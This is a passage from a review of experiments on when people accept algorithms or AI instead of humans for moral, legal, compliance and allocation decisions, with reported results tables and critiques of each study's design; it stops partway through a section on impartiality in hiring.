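Their first experiment tested whether people believe algorithms maximize. They asked each of 707 people about one of seven decisions at a health insurance company, such as which customers should receive advertisements or whether to cover a prescribed medicine. Participants judged how likely a human employee and an algorithm were to consider only data and measurable costs and benefits. On a 5-point scale, the algorithm scored 0.83 points higher than the human. The gap was about the same for all seven decisions, so people do not think algorithms maximize more when a decision is morally serious. If maximization explains why people object more to algorithms in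 those cases, it must be because they find maximizing less acceptable there.

The second experiment, with 706 people, tested that part. Participants first rated from 1 to 5 how much one of the seven decisions touched their beliefs about right and wrong (their moral conviction). They then read that the company had always used a human for this decision but was considering using an algorithm instead. They rated how likely they would be to change insurers if it did so, from 1 (would not) to 5 (would), and how acceptable it was for the company to decide by maximizing.

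| Decision | Moral conviction | Acceptability of maximizing | Intention to leave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who receives advertisements | 2.26 | 3.43 | 1.81 |
| When to ask about renewal | 2.27 | 3.19 | 1.86 |
| Which agent a customer gets | 2.22 | 3.12 | 2.11 |
| What the customer pays | 3.02 | 3.05 | 2.57 |
| Which doctors to recommend | 2.87 | 2.84 | 2.68 |
| Who qualifies for a plan | 2.81 | 2.79 | 2.94 |
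| Whether to cover a medicine | 3.63 | 2.48 | 3.38 |

Intention to leave rises with moral conviction, with a correlation of .93 between the two columns. The correlation with the acceptability of maximizing is stronger, at −.96. However, these correlations come from only seven averages, which leave out the differences between people. Among individual participants, moral conviction and intention to leave correlated at .42, so conviction accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in their intention to leave.

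The average answers also covered a modest range, from below 2 ("a slight chance") for advertisements to between a moderate and a good chance for the medicine. No participant in this experiment rated a human decider, so the figures measure people's dislike of the switch to an algorithm, which may include some dislike of any change to a decision that affects their health.

A further experiment with the medicine decision added the human. About 1,500 people read either that a new employee would decide which prescriptions the company covers, or that a new algorithm would. Half of each group also read that the company would train this decider to maximize "specific concrete measures of outcomes", going only by measurable costs and benefits. Intention to leave, on the same 5-point scale, came out as follows:

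| | No mention of maximizing | Trained to maximize |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human employee | 2.10 | 2.66 |
| Algorithm | 2.91 | 3.08 |

Training the human to maximize raised people's intention to leave by 0.56 points. The same training raised it by only 0.17 points for the algorithm, presumably because people already assumed that an algorithm would maximize. Without the training, intention to leave was 0.81 points higher for the algorithm than for the human. With it, the gap fell by about half, to 0.42 points, as people now expected the human to decide like a machine.

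This is the strongest evidence for the maximization account, because the experimenters changed the belief instead of only measuring it. But the passage about training may have changed other beliefs too. It doesn't say which outcomes the company wants to maximize, and a customer may well suspect profit. An employee who goes only by data also can't depart from a rule in a particular case or consider a patient's circumstances. Any of these beliefs could drive customers away. The remaining 0.42 points must have some other source. Dietvorst and Bartels suggest that people still expect a trained human to consider moral rules.

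### Six choices between two groups of people

The clearest side-by-side comparison comes from two more experiments in the same series, with 201 and 405 participants. Everyone considered six situations in which one of two groups of people would get something:

- coupons for local shops
- a flyer advertising a local shop
- a greeting, when both groups enter a shop at the same time
- the last free table in a restaurant before it closes
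- priority in getting the electricity back after a severe storm
- rescue by helicopter during a severe flood

The groups differed only in average age, size and the share of women. Participants made two such choices of each kind themselves, to get a feel for the problem. They then read that a person and an algorithm were equally accurate and performed equally well. For each situation, they rated their preference on a scale from 1 (would only ever consider the person) to 7 (would only ever consider the algorithm), with 4 meaning no preference.

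The published table of averages carries the row labels of the insurance experiment, such as "Premium" and "Agent", so the reader has to work out which row belongs to which situation. Importance ratings identify the flood and the power cut with little doubt. Two rows with very low moral conviction must be the flyers and the coupons, and the remaining two the greeting and the restaurant table, although the order within each pair is uncertain. These are the averages for the larger experiment:

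| Situation | Preference (1 = person, 7 = algorithm) | Moral conviction (1–5) | Importance (1–5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flyers and coupons | 4.41 and 4.51 | 1.88 and 1.77 | 1.79 and 1.70 |
| Greeting and restaurant table | 3.72 and 3.83 | 2.16 and 2.38 | 1.62 and 2.10 |
| Electricity repair | 3.45 | 3.18 | 3.21 |
| Flood rescue | 3.18 | 3.69 | 4.41 |

Preference shifts towards the person as moral conviction rises, with a correlation of −.92 across the six situations and −.95 in the smaller experiment. This supports the weak claim that acceptance falls as moral weight rises. It fits the strong claim poorly, because preference varies by only 1.3 points on a 7-point scale between flyers and flood rescue, with no sharp drop at any point.

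Even for the flood, the average answer was 3.18, less than a point below indifference (4), and the standard deviation was 1.98. If nobody had preferred the algorithm, all the answers would have been between 1 and 4, and the standard deviation could have been at most about 1.3 with that average. So a good number of participants must have wanted the algorithm to decide whom the helicopter picks up.

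Preference for the algorithm drops most, by about 0.6 points, between the advertising tasks and the tasks of greeting customers or seating diners, although moral conviction rises only slightly. From there to the power cut, moral conviction rises by at least 0.8 and preference drops by less than 0.4. Greeting customers and seating diners are trivial matters, but people usually do them face to face. Part of the decline may therefore come from a wish for personal treatment and have little to do with morality.

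Deciding the order in which a limited number of crews should repair broken power lines is a typical technical task. Yet people leaned towards having a human decide, and rated the task above the middle of the scale for moral conviction. The question's wording helps to explain this, since it was about which group of people should get priority. A crew that always goes where it can reconnect the most homes per hour will leave an isolated farmhouse until last, and somebody there may depend on an electric breathing machine. The task would have looked more technical if the question had been about the quickest route between broken lines.

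The pattern also appeared within individual people. Of those whose answers varied enough to calculate a correlation, 72% in the larger experiment and 75% in the smaller preferred the algorithm less in situations where they felt more moral conviction. In the larger experiment, 87 people, roughly a fifth of the participants, gave all six situations the same rating, either on who should decide or on moral conviction, so the supposed boundary could not be observed in their answers.

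The statement that both deciders are "equally accurate" was supposed to remove doubts about performance, but it means very little for a flood rescue. There is no correct answer to whether four 20-year-olds should be rescued before two 60-year-olds. Participants could accept that the algorithm performs as well as the person and still suspect that it would choose by a standard they do not share. A preference for the person might therefore reflect either a principled objection to a machine deciding or worry that it would choose badly.

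### Moral weight or high stakes

A flood rescue is more of a moral matter than a flyer, but it is also far more important, so Dietvorst and Bartels tried to separate morality from importance with a statistical control. In the larger experiment, participants also rated how important each decision was, how high the stakes were and how serious a mistake would be. Among people who faced the same situation and saw it as equally important, each extra point of moral conviction was associated with a 0.25-point lower preference for the algorithm. Among people with equal moral conviction, each extra point of importance was associated with a change of 0.01 points, which is close to zero.

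This is some evidence that moral weight matters more than importance. However, average importance and average moral conviction are almost perfectly correlated across the six situations (about .97), so comparing situations cannot separate their effects. The result therefore depends on comparing people who rate the same situation differently, and people who feel strong moral conviction about restaurant tables may be unusual in other ways. The effect is also small, since moving from the bottom to the top of the moral conviction scale would shift the preference by only one point out of seven.

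Economists at Ostfalia University in Germany focused on the stakes of the decision. In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) had 143 students imagine running a business that offers one of six services and choose between a human expert and an algorithm to carry it out. The students knew that the experts succeeded 60% of the time and the algorithm 70%. They earned €4 if their choice succeeded, which was decided by drawing from a pack of ten cards, with seven winning cards for the algorithm and six for the expert. Choosing the expert therefore lowered a student's expected earnings by 40 cents, whatever the service was.

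| Service | Perceived gravity (0–10) | Chose the algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluating MRI scans | 9.42 | 54% |
| Driving passengers | 8.88 | 52% |
| Assessing criminal case files | 8.68 | 45% |
| Selecting recipes for meal boxes | 7.87 | 61% |
| Matching people on a dating site | 6.33 | 75% |
| Forecasting the weather | 5.52 | 76% |

In the three serious cases, 50.7% of the students chose the algorithm, compared with 70.8% in the three trivial ones. The researchers had expected the opposite, since people who take more care over serious decisions should be more likely to notice the algorithm's better odds. For each extra point of perceived seriousness, students were about 4 percentage points less likely to choose the algorithm.

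The MRI scans are the most informative case. Checking a scan for a tumour is a technical task by the usual definition, because there is a right answer and the doctor does not have to sacrifice one patient for another. Yet nearly half of the students paid to keep the machine from doing it. High stakes seem able to produce aversion without a moral trade-off.

The matchmaking result was the opposite of the Facebook advertisement result. Three quarters of the students let an algorithm do the matching, even though matchmaking is the standard example of a subjective task. They knew the algorithm was better than the staff, they could earn money by choosing it, and they were picking a service for customers instead of a partner for themselves. Any of those differences could explain the result, and only 24 students faced this case. Still, it suggests that people distrust algorithms less in subjective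 tasks when they are confident that the algorithm works.

The six services differ in much more than their consequences. In a follow-up, *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision* (2026), Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues varied only the consequences. They asked 150 students to pick an adviser for a complicated business decision, either a management consultant with a 60% success rate or a computer program with a 70% success rate. Half read that the decision would barely affect the company's profits, and half that a mistake could threaten the company's existence. A success earned €1 in both groups.

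With low stakes, 17.3% of the students chose the consultant, and with high stakes 30.7% did. The p-value was 0.056, so if stakes had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance in about 6 of 100 such experiments. This narrowly misses the usual threshold of 5 in 100, although Filiz and colleagues call it significant. They put more weight on the 99 business students, among whom the share choosing the consultant rose from 11.5% to 36.2%. Among the other 51 students, it fell slightly, from 7 of 23 to 6 of 28. Nobody predicted that only business students would respond to stakes, so the full sample is the safer basis for a conclusion. Stakes probably had an effect, but its size is uncertain.

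The students in these two experiments did not rate their moral conviction, and Dietvorst and Bartels's control used ratings of importance instead of changing the stakes. The two lines of research are therefore compatible. High stakes probably increase aversion somewhat even in a business decision, and moral conviction seems to add to it. Other evidence on stakes is mixed. Castelo's team report that consumers trust algorithms less when more depends on the task, while Filiz and colleagues cite a scenario study by Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova in which the size of the consequences made no difference.

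### The expectation that AI is utilitarian

If people think that machines maximize, they should also expect AI to give utilitarian moral advice. Utilitarianism, the best-known form of consequentialism, holds that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. In extreme cases, that means killing one person to save several. Myers and Everett (2025) tested this prediction in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, using four studies of artificial moral advisers, all with participants living in the United Kingdom.

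In the first study, 1,008 participants read moral dilemmas. In one, people are hiding from enemy soldiers in a cellar, and a crying baby will give them away unless somebody smothers it. An adviser, either a human expert or an AI, recommended the sacrifice because of "the greater good" or rejected it because killing is wrong. Each piece of advice was worded the same whether it came from the human or the AI. Participants trusted the AI less than the human expert, were less willing to rely on it in future and would blame someone more for following its advice.

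People trusted an adviser more when they agreed with its advice, but they still trusted the human more than the AI. Those who agreed with a human adviser expected to agree again on another problem, while those who agreed with an AI were less likely to expect this.

In the second study, 1,030 participants were less surprised by a utilitarian answer from an AI than from a human, and more surprised when an AI refused to sacrifice anybody. In the last study, 377 participants saw the records of four unnamed advisers across three versions of a dilemma and guessed which was most likely to be an AI. Almost half (48.5%) picked the adviser who recommended the sacrifice every time, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. Participants most often picked the adviser who refused every time as the human (38.2%).

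People seem to expect AI to maximize in moral advice as well as in insurance, but this expectation does not explain all of the distrust. If it did, an AI that explicitly refused to kill the baby should have regained people's trust, and it did not. People trusted the AI less than the human whichever advice it gave, and in the main analyses the gap did not differ reliably between the two kinds of advice. In the second study, once Myers and Everett accounted for participants' own views on the dilemmas that involved killing, recommending the sacrifice reduced trust in the human more than trust in the AI. They suggest that people forgive an AI more easily for doing what they expected of it.

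In a smaller study in the same series, 189 participants saw three advisers, none of whom always recommended the sacrifice. They thought the adviser most likely to be the AI was one who changed the verdict when the killer used a pillow instead of a hand, but not when the number of people saved rose from 5 to 100. So people may also think of AI as erratic and insensitive to what matters. This image is very different from the earlier one, and people who object to an erratic machine are objecting to its performance.

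### Weighing the explanations

There are four competing explanations for why people accept machines in decisions about flyers but hesitate over them in decisions about floods: maximization, subjectivity, high stakes and the machine's apparent lack of a mind.

Maximization is the explanation with the best experimental support, but that support comes from a single decision by a company that customers may not trust. Changing the human's method removed about half of the gap between human and machine. The explanation fits the insurance results, where people think algorithms maximize everywhere but mind it only in some cases. It fits the restaurant seating result less well, since few people would be outraged by a rule for seating diners, yet they still lean slightly towards a human.

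Subjectivity can explain the results for dating advertisements and Lee's results on hiring, and it may overlap with maximization. Dietvorst and Bartels point out that pursuing one fixed goal seems wrong for any problem without a universal answer, such as choosing art for a home. On this view, people dislike algorithms for subjective and moral tasks for the same reason. Subjectivity alone does not seem to cause aversion, since Antoniou found none for economic questions, some of which were subjective. None of these experiments had the same participants rate both the moral weight and the subjectivity of a task, which would be the simplest way to see which one predicts their preference.

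Of the possible explanations, the stakes were tested most cleanly, because the 2026 experiment changed nothing else, but that result is the least certain. The stakes also cannot be the whole explanation. Whether a barista gets a few hours' notice matters about as much as whether a call centre employee gets a good evaluation, but the algorithm was at a disadvantage only in the evaluation.

The stock index experiment indirectly supports Bigman and Gray's preferred explanation, that people object to machines making moral decisions because machines lack a mind. After reading that algorithms can create art and music and understand emotions, participants relied on the algorithm almost as much for a "subjective" forecast (0.36) as for an "objective" one (0.40). Reading about these abilities closed most of the gap, whereas HealthComp's expressive voice had made hardly any difference. But participants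 may have thought the algorithm more competent, since understanding emotions helps in judging a market driven by feelings. The lack of a mind could also explain why an employee who maximizes loses fewer customers than an algorithm that maximizes. It cannot explain why the employee loses any, because people trained to maximize can still think and feel.

These explanations differ on what might make people accept machines in moral tasks. If people object to machines maximizing outcomes, they might accept an algorithm that follows moral rules. Dietvorst and Bartels doubt that a designer could write such rules, because people disagree about them and the rules conflict. If people doubt the machine's ability, as many of Lee's participants indicated, a record of good performance should help, though Castelo's team found that such evidence persuades people less when a task seems subjective. If people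 want the decision maker to have a mind, neither moral rules nor a good record would be enough.

Dietvorst and Bartels tried to make the same trade-off more or less moral while holding everything else constant, but their attempts either failed to change people's moral conviction or changed other things as well. They knew of no other team that had succeeded. They also cite an earlier study by Jago, in which people expected humans to make more ethical decisions than algorithms in five fields, but the gap did not differ reliably between the fields. People's greater aversion to machines in moral tasks than in technical ones is well documented in two sets of decisions, insurance and the six allocation tasks, but its cause is still partly inferred.

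Dietvorst and Bartels also predict an exception: people will accept a machine for a moral decision that involves no trade-off, such as whether a company should make a free change to a product that will save three lives. If the change cost $15 million, they would expect people to object to a machine making the decision. They have not tested this prediction, and almost half of the students in the MRI case still rejected the better machine, even though that case involved no trade-off.

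## Experiments on punishment and rule enforcement

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) describes an experiment that includes both legal questions with a right answer, such as whether a camera lens is damaged, and questions without one, such as how much punishment a robber deserves for a death he never intended. The experiment can therefore show whether people object more to a machine judge as a case becomes more of a moral matter.

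### John Smith's three cases

In September 2020, 1,710 Americans each read one of three stories about a 25-year-old called John Smith. The sample mirrored the national population in age, gender, race and politics. In the first story, John asks for a refund on a $2,500 camera because of a smudge on the lens, and is refused. In the second, the police have found four pounds of marijuana in his car, and he asks for bail but is denied it. In the third, he has robbed a bank and waved a gun at a teller, who died of a heart attack, and he gets the maximum sentence of fifteen years.

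Participants read that the decider, whether a human or an algorithm, was highly competent. They then rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) whether the procedure was fair. The published regression gives these averages:

| Case | Human | Algorithm | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Camera refund | 3.59 | 3.24 | 0.35 |
| Bail | 4.63 | 4.22 | 0.41 |
| Sentence for manslaughter | 4.97 | 4.42 | 0.56 |

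The gap is widest for the sentence, as the weak claim predicts. But it is only 0.20 points wider than the gap for the refund, with a standard error of 0.23, so chance could easily account for the difference. Chen and colleagues see no evidence that the human advantage depends on the stakes or on whether a case calls for moral evaluation. Their data don't rule this out, though, because a true difference of 0.6 points would also fit.

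Participants' judgments of fairness depended more on the case than on whether a human or an algorithm decided it. They thought an algorithm that sentenced John to fifteen years in prison was fairer than a human who refused him a refund for a camera, perhaps because his complaint sounded justified.

The gap averaged 0.47 points across the three cases. The standard errors imply that individual answers had a standard deviation of about 2, so d is roughly 0.24, compared with 1.61 for Bigman and Gray's parole board. Part of the difference probably comes from the question, which was about the procedure rather than who should decide. Chen's team also vouched for the algorithm's accuracy, which Bigman and Gray did not do for their parole computer. Still, the algorithm's scores for bail and sentencing are above the middle of the scale, which is hard to reconcile with the strong claim.

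### Hearings and understandable decisions

The same experiment varied two features of the procedure. In half of the stories, John had a hearing. If the decider was an algorithm, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and the algorithm assessed his credibility and emotions. At the end of half of the stories, participants also learned that the decider had followed a flowchart, so anybody could retrace the decision and see how much each factor counted. In the other half, the reasoning was rigorous but too complex to describe in simple terms.

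Each feature raised fairness ratings by about 0.3 points. Chen and colleagues reran the bail case in March 2021 with 5,086 people to test whether the features helped the human and the algorithm equally. The overall gap between the two was 0.58 points (d of about 0.33).

| Bail decision by | No hearing | Hearing | Hard to follow | Easy to follow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 4.59 | 4.95 | 4.60 | 4.94 |
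| Algorithm | 4.08 | 4.30 | 4.06 | 4.32 |

Participants rated both deciders higher when they held a hearing, by 0.23 points for the algorithm and 0.36 for the human, and the difference between those gains was within chance. Because both deciders gained, neither a hearing nor an explanation closes the gap when both provide it. The gap disappears only when an algorithm that holds a hearing and explains its decision is compared with a human who does neither, with both scoring about 4.4.

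Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting" and think it could happen in practice, since many human proceedings involve no hearing and a machine might offer one cheaply. Whether it would work depends on what people compare the machine with, because a defendant used to human hearings would lose them.

In the bail study, participants also estimated how often the decider was right, and rated whether it had considered all the facts, whether it had understood John's perspective and whether John felt he had been able to make his case. In a mediation analysis, beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29% of the gap and thoroughness for 27%. The qualities that seem most human accounted for less, with understanding at 12% and John's chance to speak at 2%. People seem to have objected mainly because they doubted the algorithm's performance, even though they had read that it was very accurate.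 Like Bigman and Gray's mediation analysis, though, this one cannot establish causes.

*Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms* (2023) gives more support to the idea that emotion affects trust in algorithms. In its first experiment, trust averaged 6.64 for a human judge and 5.71 for an algorithmic one (d of about 0.5). Cases were simple, technically complicated or emotionally complicated. Participants trusted the algorithm less in the emotional case than in the simple one, though this effect was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). Technical complications made no reliable difference. Participants acknowledged that algorithms would be cheaper and faster.

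Newer experiments have mostly found the same gap. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, found that people considered AI judges less fair in both their procedures and their treatment of people. *Psychological features of dispute content and public acceptance of AI* (2026) reports that acceptance varies systematically with the content of the dispute, beyond differences between individuals. The study started from a contrast between personal and institutional disputes, another distinction that would overlap only partly with moral weight.

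Advice from a machine seems to meet less resistance. *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* (2025) describes two experiments in which mock jurors received conflicting recommendations from a judge and an AI system. According to *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment*, a 2026 reanalysis, mitigating circumstances changed the sentences jurors chose, but whether a recommendation came from the judge or the AI made no significant difference.

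### A human who signs off

If people mainly doubt a machine's accuracy and thoroughness, adding a human should help to the extent that the human checks the machine's work. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, tested this in two experiments with 7,651 people, again on sentencing, bail and arbitration. Participants read about a human judge, an algorithm, or a judge who saw the algorithm's recommendation but had the final word. The human's review was thorough in some versions and brief in others, according to a notice of a talk on the study in the Dutch law journal NJB.

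The mixed procedure removed the gap even when the judge barely looked at the recommendation. Demir's team likewise found that people viewed joint human-AI decisions much as they viewed human ones. The first finding is hard to reconcile with the mediation result, because a judge who only glances at a recommendation adds little accuracy. People may assume that even a glance catches gross mistakes, or they may care that a human holds the authority, however the human uses it.

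The effect was complete among White and conservative participants but only partial among Black liberals. The published abstract doesn't explain this difference. One possible reason is that people who expect courts to treat them badly have less faith that a judge would correct a biased recommendation. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which a nominal human check makes a flawed automated process look legitimate.

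### Presence or discretion

Giving a judge the final word over a machine adds both a human presence and discretion, the freedom to depart from a rule in a particular case. Two laboratory experiments in early 2020 separated these factors.

Students acted as deciders or workers. Each decider proposed one of six rules for dividing money between two workers, such as equal shares or pay according to results, and a computer drew one of the proposals by lot. Without learning which rule had been drawn, the workers chose who would apply it to them. They then spent eight minutes dragging sliders to the middle of a screen, earning 10 cents per slider. The computer doubled the earnings of one randomly chosen worker in each pair, so reasonable people could disagree about how to divide the pair's total.

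In the first experiment, workers could choose a computer that applied the rule automatically or a human who would see the results and could switch to another rule. Workers paid 10 cents to state a preference, and could also decline to choose. In the second experiment, the human could still switch rules but would lose the whole €10 fee for doing so, which made a switch very unlikely.

| Workers' choice | Human free to change the rule | Human who pays to change it |
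| --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 33 of 60 | 8 of 58 |
| Computer | 11 of 60 | 11 of 58 |
| No preference | 16 of 60 | 39 of 58 |

Support for the human fell sharply when the human could not set the rule aside, while the computer had 11 supporters both times. The experimenters concluded that people value a decider who can make exceptions, rather than disliking algorithms as such. On this account, a clerk who only carries out rules has no advantage over a computer, and people who object to a machine judge are objecting to rigid judging.

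The evidence for this is suggestive but thin. The participants were students at a technical university, and the two groups took part some weeks apart, so participants were not randomly assigned between them. The workers also didn't know the rule, so they could have wanted a human who could change it as protection against a bad rule, even if they had no view about morality.

Only 4 of the 20 deciders who could change the rule for free did so, and all four returned to the rule they had first proposed. No decider seems to have tailored the split to a particular pair. The workers valued the possibility of an exception, and they may have overestimated how often a human would make one.

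Who benefits from discretion probably matters too. Workers who ended up with the human who had discretion positioned 19 sliders correctly on average, compared with 28 for those who ended up with the computer. The weaker workers may have hoped for leniency, or people may try less hard when they expect it.

*Judged by Robots* (Locci and Massoni, 2025) studied discretion in punishment using a game played for real money. In each round, four players received 200 points each and decided how much to pay into a common project that benefited all four. Anyone who paid in less than the full amount had to be punished, and could choose whether a computer or a fifth player with no stake in the project would do it. One version of the game had two penalty scales. Someone who had paid in half would lose 95 points on one scale or 150 on the other. The computer picked a scale at random, while the human was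 free to choose.

Players considered the milder penalty fairer when a human had chosen it than when the computer had picked it at random. There was no reliable difference for the harsher penalty, or when both punishers had to follow one fixed scale. People seem to give a human credit for choosing mercy. However, players rated only the punisher they had chosen, so the two groups may have differed from the start. When the penalty was uncertain, rule-breakers with large offences, who had the most reason to fear an angry human, tended to prefer the computer.

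So discretion can be an advantage or a drawback, and people do not always prefer it, even in decisions about dividing money. In *Ruled by robots* (2024), over 60% of participants preferred an algorithm to a human for redistribution, although they regarded the human's decisions more favourably. The flowchart result is also hard to reconcile with the discretion account. A judge whose every step anyone can retrace has little room for exceptions, yet people rated that judge as fairer than one whose reasoning they could not follow.

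### Upholding rules that others have made

If rigidity is the problem in sentencing, it could be an advantage in enforcing rules. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes moral decision-making from moral compliance, which means upholding norms that others have already settled. For example, an AI that checks suppliers for forced labour does not have to decide whether forced labour is wrong.

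In the first four experiments, participants read about a company that wanted to behave ethically and had put either an AI system or one of its own executives in charge of checking that it did. Both had completed the same ethics training. Participants also read that the company had a financial reason to be lax. In three experiments, they rated how likely they were to buy the company's products. In the bank experiment, they also rated how appropriate the arrangement was. All scales ran from 1 to 7.

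| Company | AI checks | Executive checks | d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Athletic shoes | 4.88 | 4.53 | 0.26 |
| Milk | 5.14 | 4.64 | 0.42 |
| T-shirts | 4.86 | 4.48 | 0.32 |
| Bank | 5.24 | 4.21 | 0.73 |
| Shoes, second experiment | 4.85 | 4.53 | 0.21 |
| Shoes, the checker has put profit first before | 3.49 | 3.19 | 0.22 |

The AI did better in every comparison, although the last two differences are not individually significant. The bank result is the most relevant to the earlier experiments because Nyilasy's team adapted the questions about appropriateness from Bigman and Gray. People preferred a machine for checking compliance, whereas the parole computer scored far below the committee on much the same measure. The intention to buy shoes is a less direct measure, because a shopper may buy them without having thought about who should enforce labour standards.

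Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the preference to perceived ulterior motives. People expect an executive to protect a bonus, which a machine doesn't have. In the bank experiment, participants rated the executive's ulterior motives at 4.36 and the AI's at 3.02, and this difference statistically explained part of the preference.

The researchers tried to confirm this explanation in the fourth experiment by manipulating the checker's motives. Half of the 601 participants read that the checker, human or AI, had previously put financial gain above the ethical guidelines. If suspicion of motives drives the preference for the AI, giving both checkers a bad record should have shrunk it, but the AI's lead was 0.30 points with the bad record and 0.32 without. The researchers respond that people still suspected the human more than the AI when both had a bad record. That is true, but the difference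 in suspicion narrowed from 0.75 points to 0.50 while the preference barely changed, so the test doesn't support the explanation. People may instead think that a machine is better at combing through supplier records.

The fifth experiment, which the team preregistered, is the only one that compares the two roles directly. In its scenario, a clothing company wants to avoid forced labour in its supply chain. For 153 participants, the company has already committed to outside standards and needs someone to make sure it follows them. For the other 149, it has no standards yet and needs someone to define them. Participants moved a slider between a human called Everett and an AI called Evalu8 to show which they thought would lead to more ethical outcomes, with 100 meaning the AI.

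The role affected people's preferences, which averaged 46.9 for upholding the standards and 34.5 for defining them (d = 0.34). The average for upholding was not statistically distinguishable from 50, the point of no preference in a side-by-side comparison of the human and the AI. When people explained their views in their own words, 35% of those asked about upholding the standards mentioned the AI's lack of ulterior motives, compared with 18% of those asked about defining them. The idea that moral matters need a human appeared in 33% of answers about upholding and 52% of answers about defining.

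Participants accepted AI as a compliance officer about as readily as a human, and they preferred AI when the only human alternative was an executive with a financial interest in ignoring violations. No participants read about an independent human inspector.

### Judging when the norm is unclear

Cases where people are undecided fall between upholding a settled norm and defining a new one. *Exploring condition in which people accept AI over human judgements* (Yamamoto and Suzuki, 2025) used one such case, in which an employee refuses to help a colleague with a reputation for selfishness. In theory, refusing may be justified because it discourages selfish behaviour, but most people in the experiment rated the refusal as close to neutral.

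Participants then saw a manager, human or AI, call the refusal good or bad. They accepted the verdict equally from either, though they were a little less willing to accept a negative one. In a second experiment, participants saw opposing verdicts from a human and an AI side by side. They preferred the AI's verdict when the AI called the refusal good and the human called it bad, but had no preference when the roles were reversed.

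*When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?*, the researchers' own account of the work, suggests an explanation but stresses that they did not test it. A human manager who approves of the refusal may seem to endorse revenge, while an AI that gives the same verdict may seem to be impersonally applying a rule. This resembles the ulterior motives account, in which machines also benefit because people read less into what they do. The result is a single asymmetry in a second experiment, after the first found nothing, so it needs to be replicated before anyone builds on it.

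### Whether enforcement falls on the accepted side

Much of governing consists of applying rules that others made, such as inspecting kitchens, checking tax returns or fining drivers. If the findings on compliance in companies also hold for governments, people could accept machines in a large part of government while rejecting them as sentencing judges.

In *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures* (February 2026), Suri, Gächter and Kube tested whether 977 Americans would obey a pointless rule. Participants watched 20 coins, worth 10 cents each, vanish at one per second, and could stop the clock and keep the rest. The rule was to wait until a sign changed, which cost them $1.20. Breaking it carried no penalty and hurt nobody. When participants read that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, 64.3% obeyed, compared with 63.9% when another participant had chosen it. People evidently do not disregard a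 rule just because a machine wrote it. But obeying a harmless rule in a paid experiment is very different from accepting a machine that can fine them.

Grolleau, Mungan and Mzoughi (2024), in *Perceptions of Justice*, asked 209 people how well a punishment would deter others. Participants rated two hours of community service for leaving dog waste on the pavement as a stronger deterrent when an AI program imposed it than when a judge did. There was no reliable difference for a year in prison for starting a fire that destroyed a forest. People also did not find the punishments less fair when they came from the AI. These results would fit a system in which machines handle petty offences, but the participants were friends, relatives and fellow students of a university class, and the AI group had many more women than the judge group.

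Other results point the opposite way. In *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023) compared several degrees of human involvement in predictive policing, school admissions and the placement of refugees. In all three, participants rated fully automated decisions as the least fair. Policing is a form of enforcement, though predicting where crime will happen differs from checking whether somebody broke a rule.

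The case of John Smith's camera is even harder to reconcile with the optimistic view. Both sides agreed that a damaged camera should be refunded, so the arbitrator only had to establish whether there was a smudge and whether it discoloured the photographs. This is about as close as a court gets to simply applying a rule, yet people still rated the human as fairer than the algorithm.

The preference may have reversed between John's case and the shoe company because the humans had different interests. Nothing in John's story suggested that the arbitrator had something to gain, whereas the executive who checked the factories worked for a company that would profit from lax checks. People may favor machines in compliance work less because the work involves rules than because they distrust the particular human being replaced. This is a conjecture, since none of these experiments varied the human's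 interests and the type of task separately. If it is right, automated enforcement would have the most support where people believe that inspectors take bribes or favor their friends, and less where they think their officials are honest.

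## Experiments on sharing out scarce goods

Assigning daycare places involves matching children to buildings, checking how far away each family lives and filling every place before the term starts, all of which a computer can do quickly. In a town with 100 applicants and 20 places, it also means deciding which 80 families go without. Allocation is the hardest case for separating moral decisions from technical ones, because the same work can be technical for the office that does it and moral for the people it turns away.

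Somebody has to choose a goal before a scarce good can be shared out. *Approaches to the Algorithmic Allocation of Public Resources* (2023), a research review, lists three ways to rank people, which are by how badly off they are beforehand, by how well off they would be afterwards, and by how much they would gain. Suppose a hospital scores health from 0 to 100 and has one course of treatment for three patients. The treatment would take Anna from 10 to 30, Ben from 60 to 90 and Carla from 35 to 75. Anna is the worst off, Ben would end up healthiest and Carla would gain the most, so each rule would give the treatment to a different patient. The review also lists goals for the resource itself, such as low cost or full use of capacity. Choosing one of these goals also affects which patient is treated, even though they sound purely technical.

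The ranking method also affects who misses out. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (2026) analyses two common methods. Hierarchical prioritization serves groups in a fixed order, while weighted prioritization gives points for several characteristics. Both can create disparities between and within groups, which depend heavily on group size. For example, suppose the town has 20 places and serves single parents first. If 10 single parents apply, 10 places remain for everyone else. If 25 apply, five of them get no place, and neither does any couple, however poor.

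A minor programming choice can affect who has to wait for a scarce good. *Exploring the roles of trust and social group preference on the legitimacy* (Lünich and Kieslich, 2022) describes a system that Bavaria used in early 2021 to give out vaccination appointments. It covered people aged 80 or over and younger people at high risk, such as medical staff. The system ranked everyone by age, but gave each of the younger people a random age between 80 and 100. People who were actually 80 therefore ranked behind about 95% of the younger group. Few of them got an appointment, and the authorities had to contact them manually.

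### Impartial machines and biased humans

People may accept machines as compliance officers because they distrust the executives the machines replace. Three online experiments from 2022 directly varied how much people distrusted the human decision-maker, mostly in decisions about jobs. The researchers focused on impartiality, meaning judging everyone by the same standard without favouring oneself or one's own group.

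In the first experiment, about 120 people imagined that they had applied for jobs at two companies. An experienced HR manager would judge the application at one, and an AI program would judge it at the other. On a scale from −10 (the human is more impartial) to +10 (the AI is more impartial), the average rating was +4.18. Yet 77% chose the manager. On average, they also thought that the manager gave them a better chance of getting the job.

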